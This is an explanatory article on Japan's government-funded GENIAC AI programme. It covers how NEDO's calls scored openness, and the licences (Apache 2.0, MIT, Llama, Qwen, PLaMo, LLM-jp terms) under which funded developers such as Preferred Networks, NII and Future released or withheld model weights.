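# Open-weight releases and licences of AI models funded by Japan's GENIAC programme

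## What is GENIAC, and what does releasing a model's weights involve?

GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, is a Japanese government programme that pays part of the cost of developing AI models in Japan. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs it with the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), the research agency that issues the calls for proposals and pays the grants. Since February 2024 the programme has backed 70 projects by start-ups, large companies, universities and research institutes. Most of the money pays for the large amounts of computing that developers need to train foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks.

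Patents and other research results belong to the grant recipient, not the state, under the rules of the latest call, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026). The developer therefore largely decides who else may have the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and on what terms. Releasing an open-weight model means letting anyone download those weights.

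### Purpose, money and cycles

To explain why it was launching GENIAC, METI said in *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2024) that whether Japanese companies can build generative AI may determine how available the technology is in Japan and how much innovation follows from it, and that companies struggled most to secure computing. METI's *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI* (2023), which announced the first call, also included the aim of training skilled software developers while the field was young. The OECD's *GENIAC* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, also mentions reducing Japan's dependence on foreign AI infrastructure. None of these aims strictly requires open weights, since a company that trains a strong model and only sells access to it also adds to Japan's capability.

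METI's planning note for the March 2025 call, *「競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」次回公募に関する検討状況について*, argues that generative AI is too young for officials to know in advance which models or teams to back. The ministry therefore invites ideas widely and then selects among them.

The terms of the grants have changed. In the first cycle, NEDO bought cloud computing in bulk. *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (Akimoto, 2025), a METI slide deck, names Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as the suppliers. Large companies received half of their costs, and smaller ones received a "fixed amount". In later calls, NEDO uses this term to mean full coverage when it applies it to joint research with universities. Smaller companies later received two thirds of eligible costs, while large companies still received half, and developers could choose their own computing provider.

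For the third cycle, NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025) capped the total at 10 billion yen and limited eligible costs to computing and outsourced data preparation, so the grant does not cover the developer's own engineers. If the work later turns a profit, NEDO may ask for some or all of the grant back. The fourth call has a budget of about 10 billion yen and no ceiling per project. Smaller firms can also claim consumables, some travel and other outsourcing.

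| Cycle | Calls for proposals | Development period | Projects | Share of eligible costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2023, February 2024 | February to August 2024 | 10 | Fixed amount for smaller firms, half for large ones |
| 2 | July 2024 | October 2024 to April 2025 | 20 | Two thirds for smaller firms, half for large ones |
| 3 | March 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | Two thirds or half |
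| 4 | January 2026 | From July 2026 | 16 | Two thirds or half |

METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) gives the periods of the first three cycles and the number of projects in the fourth. NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発* contains 30 project sheets for the first two cycles together, each a one-page public summary of what a developer will build and publish. METI (2024) counted 20 developers at the kickoff of the second cycle, which leaves ten for the first. NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧* lists the 24 projects of the third cycle. Akimoto gives 53 projects for the first three cycles, one fewer than the total from NEDO's documents. There are fewer developers than projects because some firms won more than once. The AI company ABEJA, for example, has had a project in every cycle.

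METI's aims for the projects have also shifted. Akimoto describes the first cycle as building up developers' basic strength and the later ones as aiming at practical use. The fourth cycle consists largely of specialised models for uses such as surgical video, car repair and search in a second-hand marketplace, and METI now calls this part of GENIAC "Domain-Specific Model Development". The 70 projects do not include GENIAC's separate programmes for robot models, datasets and prize contests.

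### What a developer can publish

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *AI Applications Lecture 4 Licenses and Openness*, describe a trained model mathematically as an architecture *f* and weights *θ*. The architecture is a design with blanks in it, and the weights are the long list of numbers that fills the blanks. Both are needed to define the function *f_θ*, which turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *f_θ*(*x*). Training is the search for a good *θ*.

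Releasing a model's weights means putting very large files online, usually on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, with a description (the model card) and a licence. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits, so few people own a machine that can run it, even if anyone is free to download it.

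A developer can also keep the files private and offer access through an API, which lets other people's software send inputs to the developer's servers and get outputs back. Customers can build products this way, but they cannot inspect the model or run it on their own premises, and they depend on the developer to keep the service going.

Outsiders who have the weights and the architecture can run the model on their own computers, keep confidential data in-house and train the model further for their own purposes. The developer has no practical way to recall the copies. To retrace how the developer arrived at those weights, outsiders also need the training code and the data, and Suzuki and Wang note that even then an exact copy usually requires the same settings and random seeds. The training code alone lets others repeat the method on different data, while the data lets them check what the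 model learned from or train another model on the same material. Few developers release this much. The lecture gives the example of the American institute AI2, which publishes the data pipelines and training scripts for OLMo.

Know-how is a looser category that includes blog posts, talks and papers about what worked and what failed. These can save another team a lot of expensive computing, but they do not provide a model to run.

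NEDO's project sheets mark source code, model and know-how separately, with details in small print under each mark. "Source code" often means only the code for running the finished model. "Model" can mean a small version, or weights for academic institutions and for companies that accept conditions. Such a limited release does not make the model open-weight. A developer may also publish the pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, but hold back the version trained to follow instructions, which most users want.

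### Why open weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses "open source" more strictly than people who apply the term to any downloadable model. Its draft definition for AI lists four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Exercising these freedoms requires having the system in the form a developer would choose for making changes. For a learned model, the draft says this means the weights, the code and information about the data.

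Releasing weights alone therefore does not make a model open source. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, even the phrase "open source weights" is correct only if the data information and the code that produced the weights come with them. InfoQ (2024) reported that developers must describe their data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not release all of it. The Open Source Initiative defends this choice in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, arguing that training data is not the equivalent of source code because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data.

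A release can fail to meet the standard if the developer publishes too little, such as weights under a fully permissive licence but no account of the training data. It can also fail if the licence is too restrictive, for instance by ruling out certain uses. Many well-known open-weight models fail for at least one of these reasons, and some for both.

### The main families of licences

Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive software licences that AI developers now also apply to model weights. Both allow commercial use, modification and redistribution at no charge, and disclaim all warranties. Suzuki and Wang explain that users must keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copy or derivative. The main difference is that Apache 2.0 expressly licenses the author's own patents, though a user who sues over patents can lose that licence. MIT has no express patent grant, which leaves a theoretical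 risk that the author will assert a patent against users. Neither licence protects users against third parties' patents. The French company Mistral released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, and China's DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 under MIT.

Meta releases its Llama models under a community licence that permits most commercial use, with conditions. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who distributes the model to include a set attribution notice, and it incorporates an acceptable use policy that Meta keeps on a separate web page. A company must also ask Meta for a separate licence if its services, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release. Meta may grant that licence at its sole discretion, according to the text reproduced in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024). A company that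 grows past the limit after the release does not trigger the clause. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same threshold.

According to *Llama 授權協議分析*, an unsigned bilingual summary of the Llama 4 terms, anyone who distributes Llama or a derivative must also supply a copy of the agreement and prominently display "Built with Llama", and the name of any new AI model must begin with "Llama". These branding rules probably matter more to a Japanese developer than the user limit, which is more than five times the population of Japan, because they put Meta's brand in the name of a model that the developer may want to present as a domestic achievement.

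The licence terms that apply when a developer builds on one of Alibaba's Qwen models depend on the model's series and size. In the Qwen 2.5 series, Suzuki and Wang found the 7-billion-weight instruction-following model under Apache 2.0, but the 72-billion-weight one under Alibaba's own Qianwen licence, which has a threshold of 100 million monthly users. A service that most of Japan uses could come close to that figure. As of September 2025, they found Qwen 3 and later models under Apache 2.0.

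Some developers write their own terms instead of using these families of licences. They may allow research but charge for commercial use, or they may ban particular applications. The Open RAIL-M licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids, among other things, spreading disinformation and violating privacy. Weights released without a licence are the worst case for a user, because the law reserves all rights to the owner by default.

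### What a derived model inherits

Many developers take a base model that someone else has trained and continue training it, perhaps on Japanese text or medical records, rather than starting from random weights. Because the result is a modified version of the base model, the developer needs permission from the base model's owner to distribute it and must meet the conditions of the owner's licence.

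If the base model is under Apache 2.0 or MIT, the developer must keep the notices but can otherwise publish the new model on the same terms, impose stricter ones or keep it private. Llama's licence is much more restrictive. If a company uses a GENIAC grant to train a Llama model further in Japanese and then publishes the weights, it must include the agreement, the attribution notice, the Llama name and the "Built with Llama" label. Meta's use policy and user threshold also continue to apply to everyone downstream. The company cannot relabel the whole model as Apache 2.0, because it cannot grant rights that Meta never gave it. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* says that derivatives of Llama 2 must carry the same restrictions as the original. Open RAIL-M falls in between, since the developer may choose a different licence for the derivative but must repeat the bans on use.

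A model trained from scratch avoids all this, but developers often generate training data with another company's model, and that model's licence may also cover its outputs. Mitchell shows that the Llama 3 licence barred developers from using outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama 3 family, a clause that Meta dropped in Llama 3.1.

Such terms may be less binding in court than their wording suggests. InfoQ notes that the law on copyright in weights is still developing, and the OSI's definition allows that weights may be free by their nature. A company that has taken public money is unlikely to want to test this in court.

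These questions come up in GENIAC because projects do not have to train a model from scratch. METI listed three eligible routes for the third cycle: training a new model from scratch, continuing the pretraining of an existing model from any country, and fine-tuning a model that a Japanese organisation had developed (fine-tuning is lighter, more targeted training). METI's *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026) describes the Tokyo company Sakana AI as building its model for the current cycle at low cost on top of an open one. Reviewers in both cycles had to check that a project would not infringe rights in existing models. Under the planning note for the third cycle, grant recipients must also tell METI or NEDO, on request, which outside models they use for further pretraining or for generating data.

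## Did GENIAC require or reward openness?

NEDO did not make open weights a condition of funding in its calls of February 2024, March 2025 or January 2026. It did score applicants on how much they planned to publish. In the 2024 and 2025 calls, reviewers looked for plans to open up models and code, and to publish data. In the 2026 call, they look only for plans to share know-how and the results of trials with users.

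### Duties in the research plans

METI sets GENIAC's technical conditions in a research plan, and NEDO adds application rules and scoring criteria in each call. The plan of November 2023, METI's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業 研究開発計画* (2023), does not require developers to publish their models. They had to cooperate as fully as they could when METI asked for information about their models, and take an active part in a community of developers. Those building large language models also had to have them tested. No developer was allowed to train on standard test sets such as MMLU, because training on the questions makes a model's scores misleading. These conditions gave METI, and to some extent other grant recipients, a view of the work.

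The plan also directs recipients to work on spreading their results. But its numerical target, which covers the whole research programme that GENIAC belongs to, is for at least half of the technologies to reach practical use within about three years of a project's end. A model sold only through an API would count towards that target just as an open-weight model would.

In its July 2024 plan for the second cycle, METI added a requirement that developers publish benchmark results after the project ended. Developers of general-purpose language models had to use benchmarks chosen by METI and its support contractor, while others could use an existing benchmark or design their own. However, outsiders cannot rerun the tests unless the developer also gives them the weights or some other access to the model.

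### How the scoring changed

NEDO gave openness the most prominence in its February 2024 call, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発（助成）」に係る公募要領* (2024). NEDO told applicants that reviewers would put particular emphasis on "performance" and "degree of disclosure", and added in brackets that publication was not a requirement. To judge disclosure, reviewers considered applicants' plans to publish details of their development work and to open up their models, code and data. Reviewers concentrated instead on novelty for companies with no record of building models, and on market size and the business plan for specialised models. Experienced developers of general-purpose models therefore had the most to gain from promising openness.

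In March 2025, NEDO kept the criterion and the statement that publication was not required, but dropped the sentence about particular emphasis. It asked in more detail about data, including how much of their datasets and preparation methods applicants would publish. Applicants could now also earn credit for a clearer path to practical use by letting outside users try the model during the project, which did not require releasing any weights.

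The January 2026 call made some disclosure mandatory and narrowed the rest. NEDO now requires developers to share what they learn, as far as they can make it public, through technical blogs, study-group talks or similar channels. Developers that run a trial must also publish, where possible, which problems the model solved for the user and what effect it had. NEDO says this does not necessarily mean publishing datasets, source code or models, or naming the user company. Reviewers score how much know-how and how many trial results the applicant plans to publish.

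| Call | Is publication required? | What reviewers score as disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | No | Development details, open models, code and data, with particular emphasis |
| March 2025 | No | Development details, open models and code, datasets and how the developer prepared them |
| January 2026 | Know-how and trial results, where possible | Know-how and trial results |

None of the three calls lists the points available for any criterion, and NEDO does not answer questions about how reviewers reached their decisions. An applicant in 2024 or 2025 could therefore see that openness helped, but could not tell how much revenue was worth giving up for it. For a company that sells access to its model, it made sense to promise a limited release, such as a small version or a general version without the industry-specific training. This could earn some credit while keeping the main product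 private.

Under the 2026 criteria, a promise to release weights earns no points as disclosure, but a good series of blog posts does. An applicant may still want to release weights to attract users or recruits, but the scoring no longer gives it a reason to. NEDO offers extra points for a trial with users, and more if the user is an overseas company. The developer can provide the model for the trial in any form, including through an API or a demonstration website, but it must be free during the project.

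Disclosure still matters, although the government now asks developers to share lessons rather than models. METI's first round of screening uses a limited set of criteria, which includes disclosure but not market size or the plan for wider use. NEDO also lets a developer run its trial in another department or a group company, on the understanding that it publishes know-how and results that other firms can use.

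NEDO has imposed firmer sharing duties in GENIAC's separate call for robot models, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）（補助）【GX】」の公募要領* (2026), which has a budget of 24 billion yen. There too, NEDO scores disclosure through papers, blogs and talks, but recipients must also feed their results back into two other METI and NEDO projects, one building a data platform for robotics and the other a shared model for robots. A developer that uses the grant to build its own computing cluster must publish how it did so in a form that others can copy. A developer that opts to build a robot and a new data-collection site must keep the site running for three years after the project and offer it on fair terms to other developers who ask. NEDO can evidently make sharing a binding condition, so the absence of such a condition for weights looks like a policy choice.

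### Safeguards against leaks

As NEDO narrowed what it rewarded as openness, it also asked developers to guard their technology more closely. Applicants in 2024 already had to submit a form on how they managed information. In March 2025 the form covered measures against technology leaks, and NEDO warned that it might ask for further cooperation after selection.

In January 2026, NEDO spelled out the measures. Each developer must identify its "core important technologies", which NEDO defines as useful and central technology, including software, that is not publicly known. It must then do the following:

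- limit access to the employees who need it, and set internal rules for this;
- give those employees pay or positions that make them less likely to leave, obtain confidentiality pledges from those who do, and try to get their agreement not to work for competitors;
- sign confidentiality agreements with any business partners that hold the technology, ask them to take similar measures, and check regularly that they do.

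NEDO can ask for progress reports and order corrections. If a developer ignores them, NEDO may take steps equivalent to cancelling the grant.

These rules do not forbid open weights. They cover only technology that is not public, and the developer decides what to list, so it could leave the weights off and publish them while keeping its training methods secret. But the call does not say how the rules apply to weights, and a cautious legal department may well prefer to list them. The rules also make the duty to share know-how harder to meet, because the engineers who know enough to write a useful blog post are likely to be the ones with access to the core technology. A developer risks a weaker score on disclosure when it applies if it publishes too little, and could lose its grant if it lets protected technology out.

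### Ownership, credit and repayment

The grant recipient owns the results, so NEDO has no model of its own to publish if a developer decides against a release. Under the 2024 and 2025 calls, a developer had to tell NEDO before announcing or publishing any result, normally one month before a press release or two months before a press conference. The developer and NEDO then agreed on the content. The developer also had to state that the result came from a METI and NEDO project, unless it had a special reason not to. The 2026 call does not repeat this clause, but it binds recipients to NEDO's grant rules, which the earlier calls cite as the basis for the duty.

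The credit line helps the public to trace which models taxpayers supported. It does not give anyone permission to use them.

In all three calls, a mandatory criterion covers whether a project respects intellectual property in existing models and data, so a strong score elsewhere should not make up for failing to do so. This requirement applies to both open and private models.

The repayment rule gives developers a slight financial reason to be open. METI set out the standard formula in the 2023 plan:

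repayment = (*A* − *B*) × *C*/*D* − *E*

Here *A* is the total operating profit so far from products based on the project, *B* is the project's eligible costs, *C* is the grant, *D* is everything the developer has spent on the project, including later spending, and *E* is what it has already repaid. Suppose a small company had eligible costs of 300 million yen, received a grant of 200 million, and later made 450 million in profit with no further spending. It would owe (450 − 300) × 200/300, or 100 million yen. A company that gives its model away and earns nothing from it owes nothing. However, the company in this example keeps a third of each additional yen of profit while it is repaying, so the rule gives it little reason to give up a profitable product.

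### What third-cycle developers promised

NEDO's 24 project sheets for the third cycle are the best evidence of how applicants responded to the 2025 criteria. In 15 of them, the applicants promise to release some weights. In two, they offer the model only through an API or for a fee, and in seven they do not promise to provide a model.

In this count, a sheet counts as promising to release weights if it lists "model" among the results for publication, or if the text says the developer will publish one, unless the sheet restricts the model to API or paid access. Partial releases are included, but a benchmark, code or a description of the architecture is not enough.

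| Promise | Projects | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Some weights | 15 | ABEJA, AIdeaLab, Alivexis, Degas, Karakuri, NexaScience, Nomura Research Institute, ONESTRUCTION, Precision, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Ricoh, SDio, Stockmark, Turing |
| API or paid access only | 2 | AI inside, SyntheticGestalt |
| No model | 7 | Airion, Direava, Kotoba Technologies, NABLAS, Nishika, Sansan, Zen Intelligence |

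The count of 15 is generous because it includes ABEJA, Nomura Research Institute, SDio and Turing on the basis of their labels alone. ABEJA and Nomura Research Institute also name particular models they will keep private, which suggests they intend to publish others. Turing's label is less clear, since it could mean "model" and "source code" or just "model source code". A strict count without these four would be 11.

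At least eight of the 15 developers promise to release only part of what they are building. AIdeaLab, which makes video generators, lists a small model for release, and ONESTRUCTION, which works on construction data, offers models with fewer parameters. Stockmark plans to publish a model that reads general business documents, but not the version it is training for manufacturers. Only Karakuri and Rakuten use the term "open-weight". No sheet specifies the licence the developer will use, so a reader cannot tell whether a company could build a product on any of these models.

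Six of the seven developers that do not promise to release a model still plan to publish something. NABLAS, which works on fact-checking for news organisations, offers benchmark data and a technical report. Zen Intelligence plans to describe the architecture of its model for supervising building sites. The seventh developer, Kotoba Technologies, which makes speech translation software, lists nothing for publication.

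All seven won funding under a call that scored open models, so promising weights was not necessary to win. Judging how much it helped would require the losing proposals. The promises are also fairly weak. NEDO can cancel a grant over false statements in an application, but a developer that honestly planned a release and later changed its mind has not clearly made a false statement. The call is stricter about wages. Companies could earn extra points by pledging to raise pay, and a company that breaks the pledge must explain why to NEDO and announce the failure publicly, unless it has an unavoidable reason. The call has no equivalent rule for a promised model that is never released. Developers that want to apply again have some reason to keep their word, because reviewers consider the results of their earlier GENIAC projects.

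### Why developers hold weights back

Airion gives the clearest explanation on the project sheets for not publishing a model. It is building a model with about 30 billion parameters to write control programs for factory machines, and partner companies supply programs from machines in use as training data. Airion says that publishing the model would be difficult because it involves confidential manufacturing information. It plans instead to publish its benchmark, the model's scores and the results of its trials.

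The concern is reasonable, since language models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, and a factory's control program could reveal how it makes its products. ABEJA and Ricoh face a similar problem, and both withhold only some of their models. ABEJA will keep private any model it trains on a client company's data, and Ricoh excludes models that contain customer data, but both list other models for release. This is harder for Airion because it adds the partners' data to an existing language model. If it left out everything that depends on confidential data, it might have little to publish beyond the original model.

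Other developers have commercial plans for what they withhold. SyntheticGestalt, which designs drug molecules, intends to sell its model through Google Cloud's marketplace and to submit its methods to a journal only after applying for a patent. AI inside plans to build its speech model into its own products and offers outsiders an API. Nomura Research Institute will not publish its models for specific tasks in securities and insurance, and gives no reason, but it intends to charge individual clients for building such models. Stockmark is also withholding the version closest to what its industrial customers would pay for. Most of these companies do not say that they are protecting revenue, though that is the most likely explanation. The call gave them little reason not to, since NEDO scored them on the size of the market they could win as well as on how much they would publish.

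## Which developers released weights, and under which licences?

GENIAC developers have released weights on terms that range from Apache 2.0 to a licence that forbids all commercial use. Some of the strictest terms apply to large models that Japanese developers trained from scratch and could therefore license as they chose. A large company can use Future's coding model, which is built on Meta's Llama, more easily than the main models of Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company.

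The table lists releases from GENIAC-funded projects. A dash means unconfirmed.

| Developer | Cycle | Model | Size | Starting point | Licence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo | 1 | Tanuki | 8×8B | From scratch | — | 2024 |
| University of Tokyo | 1 | team_haijima_submit | About 10B | — | MIT | 2024 |
| University of Tokyo | 1 | team_kumagai_submit | About 10B | — | Llama 2 | 2024 |
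| Turing | 1 | Heron | 73B | Existing language model | — | By September 2024 |
| Preferred Networks | 1 | PLaMo-100B-Pretrained | 100B | From scratch | PLaMo Non-Commercial | October 2024 |
| National Institute of Informatics | 1 | LLM-jp-3 172B beta1 | 172B | From scratch | Own terms, approved users only | 2024 |
| National Institute of Informatics | 1 | LLM-jp-3 172B | 172B | From scratch | Own terms, approved users only | — |
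| National Institute of Informatics | 1 | llm-jp-3-172b-instruct3 | 172B | From scratch | Own terms | December 2024 |
| Preferred Networks | 2 | PLaMo 2 1B | 1B | From scratch | Apache 2.0 | February 2025 |
| Preferred Networks | 2 | PLaMo 2 8B | 8B | From scratch | PLaMo Community | February 2025 |
| Future | 2 | Llama-3.1-Future-Code-Ja-8B | 8B | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 conditions apply | June 2025 |
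| Ricoh | 3 | Qwen3-VL-Ricoh-8B-20260227 | 8B | Qwen3-VL | — | March 2026 |
| Rakuten | 3 | Rakuten AI 3.0 | — | — | — | — |

### The University of Tokyo and Stockmark

The University of Tokyo published the most complete set of materials. It organised about 200 graduates of its language-model course into seven teams, which competed to build models with about 10 billion parameters. The winning team then built the 8×8B version of Tanuki, which combines eight expert networks. NEDO reports that the project published all eight models, the training code, the datasets and an account of the development process. The 8×8B model scored 76 on JGLUE, a set of Japanese language tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

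Licences differed even within this project. The licence file in weblab-GENIAC's *team_haijima_submit* is a single line stating that the MIT licence applies, with a link to a Japanese translation. It omits the copyright notice and licence text that users must pass on. The intention is clear, but a company that wants to redistribute the model has to supply both itself.

Another team's repository, weblab-GENIAC's *team_kumagai_submit*, carries the Llama 2 licence and has an empty model card. It is also tagged "mixtral", a design by the French company Mistral. The team may have started from Meta's weights, borrowed some other part of Llama or chosen the wrong label. A cautious user would have to assume that Meta's conditions apply. They would then need to keep the licence information and, as SK Telecom explains, state that any derivative is based on Llama 2. The model's legal status is therefore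 unclear, although companies can use another model funded by the same public grant almost freely.

Stockmark, which sells AI tools for business research, also trained from scratch. Its chief technology officer, Kosuke Arima, described the first-cycle model, Stockmark LLM-100b, at the results event (METI, 2024). The company designed it to suppress false answers and to learn from a client's confidential information. For the second cycle, Stockmark planned another 100-billion-parameter model, trained on about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and able to read charts and diagrams. It tested the process on a 15-billion-parameter model before the full run.

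NEDO lists model weights among the planned results of both Stockmark projects, and for the second it lists those of the pretrained 100-billion-parameter model. Neither NEDO's sheets nor METI's report specifies a licence.

### LLM-jp-3 172B

The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute, promised to publish its model in a form that allowed commercial use, along with its code and a record of what went wrong. It trained LLM-jp-3 172B on 2.1 trillion tokens. GENIAC paid for only part of the training. NII's head, Sadao Kurohashi, said in September 2024 that pretraining would continue after the programme's Google Cloud allocation ran out, and NII's model card, *llm-jp-3-172b-instruct3*, acknowledges partial support from GENIAC.

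The National Institute of Informatics first released a preview, beta1, trained on a third of the full dataset. Its *LLM-jp-3 172B beta1 Terms of Use* required each user to apply for and obtain individual permission. Approved users could use the model commercially, modify it and redistribute it, as long as they applied the same terms to the next user and disclosed any changes.

The terms for the finished base model, the National Institute of Informatics' *LLM-jp-3 172B Terms of Use*, are stricter. They still require individual permission and allow commercial use, but they prohibit redistributing the model or any modified version. A company could train the model further on patent documents and sell access to the result, but it could not publish its version or install a copy on a customer's server. Both sets of terms also ban several uses, including health advice.

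In December 2024 the National Institute of Informatics released instruct3, the version trained to follow instructions, and described it as "fully open" in *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*. LLM-jp, the research group behind the series, notes in its list of models that the earlier beta2 version requires approval, but attaches no such note to instruct3. Instruct3 is therefore the closest to an open-weight model among the 172-billion-parameter releases. Its licence file, which LLM-jp (2024) added on 26 December, still contains its own terms of use rather than a standard licence.

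The label "fully open" fits the model's documentation better than its licence terms. The model card lists each pretraining source and its size, as well as the datasets used for instruction training. Few GENIAC developers have disclosed this much. About one trillion of the pretraining tokens, nearly half the total, are Japanese text, most of it from the web archive Common Crawl.

According to the National Institute of Informatics' *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3*, every LLM-jp-3 model with 13 billion parameters or fewer is under Apache 2.0, while the 172-billion-parameter instruct2 version has the same, more restrictive terms as its base model. In March 2025, LLM-jp adopted a policy of avoiding restrictive licences in principle, but only for future releases.

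At least one other grant recipient has built on the llm-jp models. Precision, a medical software company in the third cycle, started from versions further trained on 80 billion characters of medical text. It planned to condense a larger model into one with 13 billion parameters and publish two models.

### The PLaMo licences

Preferred Networks has used three licences for the GENIAC models in its PLaMo series, and they became less restrictive over time. It released its first-cycle GENIAC model, PLaMo-100B-Pretrained, on 15 October 2024. Users must log in to Hugging Face and accept the *PLaMo Non-Commercial License Agreement*, which covers only personal and academic use. Businesses must negotiate a separate licence.

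Academic users may modify the model but may not share the original or their modified version with anyone else, even for non-commercial purposes. Users may not train other large language models on the outputs, or use the model in education, medicine, employment or politics. Preferred Networks can end the agreement at any time, and users must then delete their copies. The company released the pretrained weights as it had promised NEDO, but these terms greatly limit how other developers can use them.

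For the second cycle, Preferred Networks had promised weights under a licence suitable for academic research. It went further in February 2025, when Preferred Networks released PLaMo 2 8B under a new community licence that allows some commercial use. NEDO confirms that the second-cycle grant supported PLaMo 2. The main rules of the Preferred Networks' *PLaMo Community License Agreement 2024* are as follows:

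| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | Commercial use means anything beyond personal or academic use, including use inside a company. |
| 2. Users | Users must be 18 or of legal age, or have a guardian's consent. |
| 3. Licence | Use is free and worldwide. Commercial users must register first, and neither they nor an affiliate may have annual revenue above 1 billion yen. |
| 4. Passing it on | Users must supply the agreement, ensure that recipients follow it, display "Built with PLaMo" and include "PLaMo" in the name of any resulting model. |
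| 5. Outputs | Users must label outputs they publish. A model trained on outputs falls under the same licence. |
| 6. Banned uses | These include crime, false information, harm to the company's reputation and anything else it reasonably considers inappropriate. |
| 7 and 8. Liability | There is no warranty. Damages are normally capped at 500 yen, and business users can claim nothing. |
| 9. Claims | Users must cover losses and third-party claims that their use causes Preferred Networks. |
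| 10. Ownership | Users own their modifications and outputs. |
| 11 and 12. Termination and changes | Preferred Networks may end the licence at once after a breach, and users must delete their copies. It may change the terms if it gives notice. |
| 13. Law | Japanese law applies, and the Tokyo District Court hears disputes. |

The most important term is Preferred Networks' revenue limit, which continues to apply after a model's release, whereas Meta checks a company's user numbers only once, as of the release date. A start-up that builds a product on PLaMo 2 8B and then grows past 1 billion yen in revenue must obtain a new licence or stop using the model commercially. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the limit, so a small subsidiary of a large group does not qualify. Ricoh and Fujitsu, which also received GENIAC grants, are far above the limit.

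Other AI developers may not expect the clause on outputs. If they train a model on data generated with PLaMo 2 8B, that model falls under the PLaMo licence, including the revenue limit and the naming rule, even if it contains none of PLaMo's weights.

Only the smallest PLaMo 2 model, Preferred Networks' *plamo-2-1b*, is free of these conditions. It is under Apache 2.0, and METI's account of the project's progress mentions a completed 1-billion-parameter model. Preferred Networks sells the instruction-following versions of the largest model, which has 31 billion parameters. Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company, allows its customers to use these versions only within its service, under its *PLaMo ライセンス契約*.

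Preferred Networks still used the community licence in 2026, for *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*, which it made with a national research institute. It is not clear whether GENIAC funded that model.

### Models built on foreign weights

Future, a Tokyo IT consultancy, set out to build 8- and 70-billion-parameter models for Japanese and software development from Llama 3.1, whose licence terms they would inherit. The Japanese text and code it had chosen for training was so noisy that benchmark scores kept falling. After Future repeatedly filtered the data, the 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 on some benchmarks, according to METI's *GENIAC to Further Support Generative AI Development in Japan* (2025).

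Mynavi News reported that Future released Llama-3.1-Future-Code-Ja-8B, a result of its GENIAC work, on Hugging Face. The model handles more than 40 programming languages, including Python, Java and COBOL, and can fill in missing code from the lines before and after it.

The name of Future's model begins with "Llama", as Meta requires. If a software house trains the model further on old banking code and delivers the result to a bank, Meta's notice, naming and use rules bind both the software house and the bank, and Future cannot waive them.

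These duties are light, however. The software house does not have to register, pay a fee or stay below a revenue limit, and it is very unlikely to exceed Meta's user threshold. If it had more than 1 billion yen in revenue, it could use Future's model commercially at once but would need a separate contract for PLaMo 2 8B. For such a company, the foreign base model brings fewer restrictions than the domestic one, although it puts Meta's brand on the product.

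ABEJA and the pharmaceutical AI company EQUES started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in the second cycle. ABEJA planned one model below 50 billion parameters and another below 10 billion, so it could not build directly on Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter model, which has a more restrictive licence. ABEJA intended to publish weights but keep versions further trained for specific tasks private. EQUES marked its model "open to discussion" on the project sheet, which does not commit it to a public download. It did publish its benchmark, which is based on Japan's national pharmacist examination.

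A base model can also pass on technical faults. ABEJA found that its Qwen-based models occasionally answered in Chinese, and further training on Japanese and English did not stop this. The company suspected that the cause was either a technique it had used to prepare the base model or Chinese text in the synthetic data used to train Qwen.

Ricoh had to check the rights to its training data as well as its base model. In the second cycle, it tested a combination of Qwen's image-reading component and Llama. It also removed non-commercial material from an existing open dataset and added data cleared for commercial use. Without this step, business users would have had doubts about the training data even if the weights had a permissive licence.

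Karakuri, which makes customer service software, tried several base models in the second cycle, including Alibaba's Qwen2VL and the Chinese model InternVL 2.5. In its project sheet, Karakuri promised weights that companies could use commercially, a more specific commitment than NEDO's label, "model". It was still working towards a release in January 2025.

Turing, which develops self-driving technology, planned to add vision to a Japanese language model in the first cycle. By September 2024 it had made the resulting 73-billion-parameter model, Heron, and its datasets public, as it had promised NEDO. METI's report doesn't specify the licence or the exact base model, both of which affect whether a carmaker could use Heron.

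In GENIAC's second cycle, AIdeaLab trained a lightweight video generator from scratch, raising its planned size from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters after poor early results. The company released a demonstration, which did not include the weights it had also promised. In the third cycle, it planned instead to build its video models from fine-tuned copies of Alibaba's Wan 2.1.

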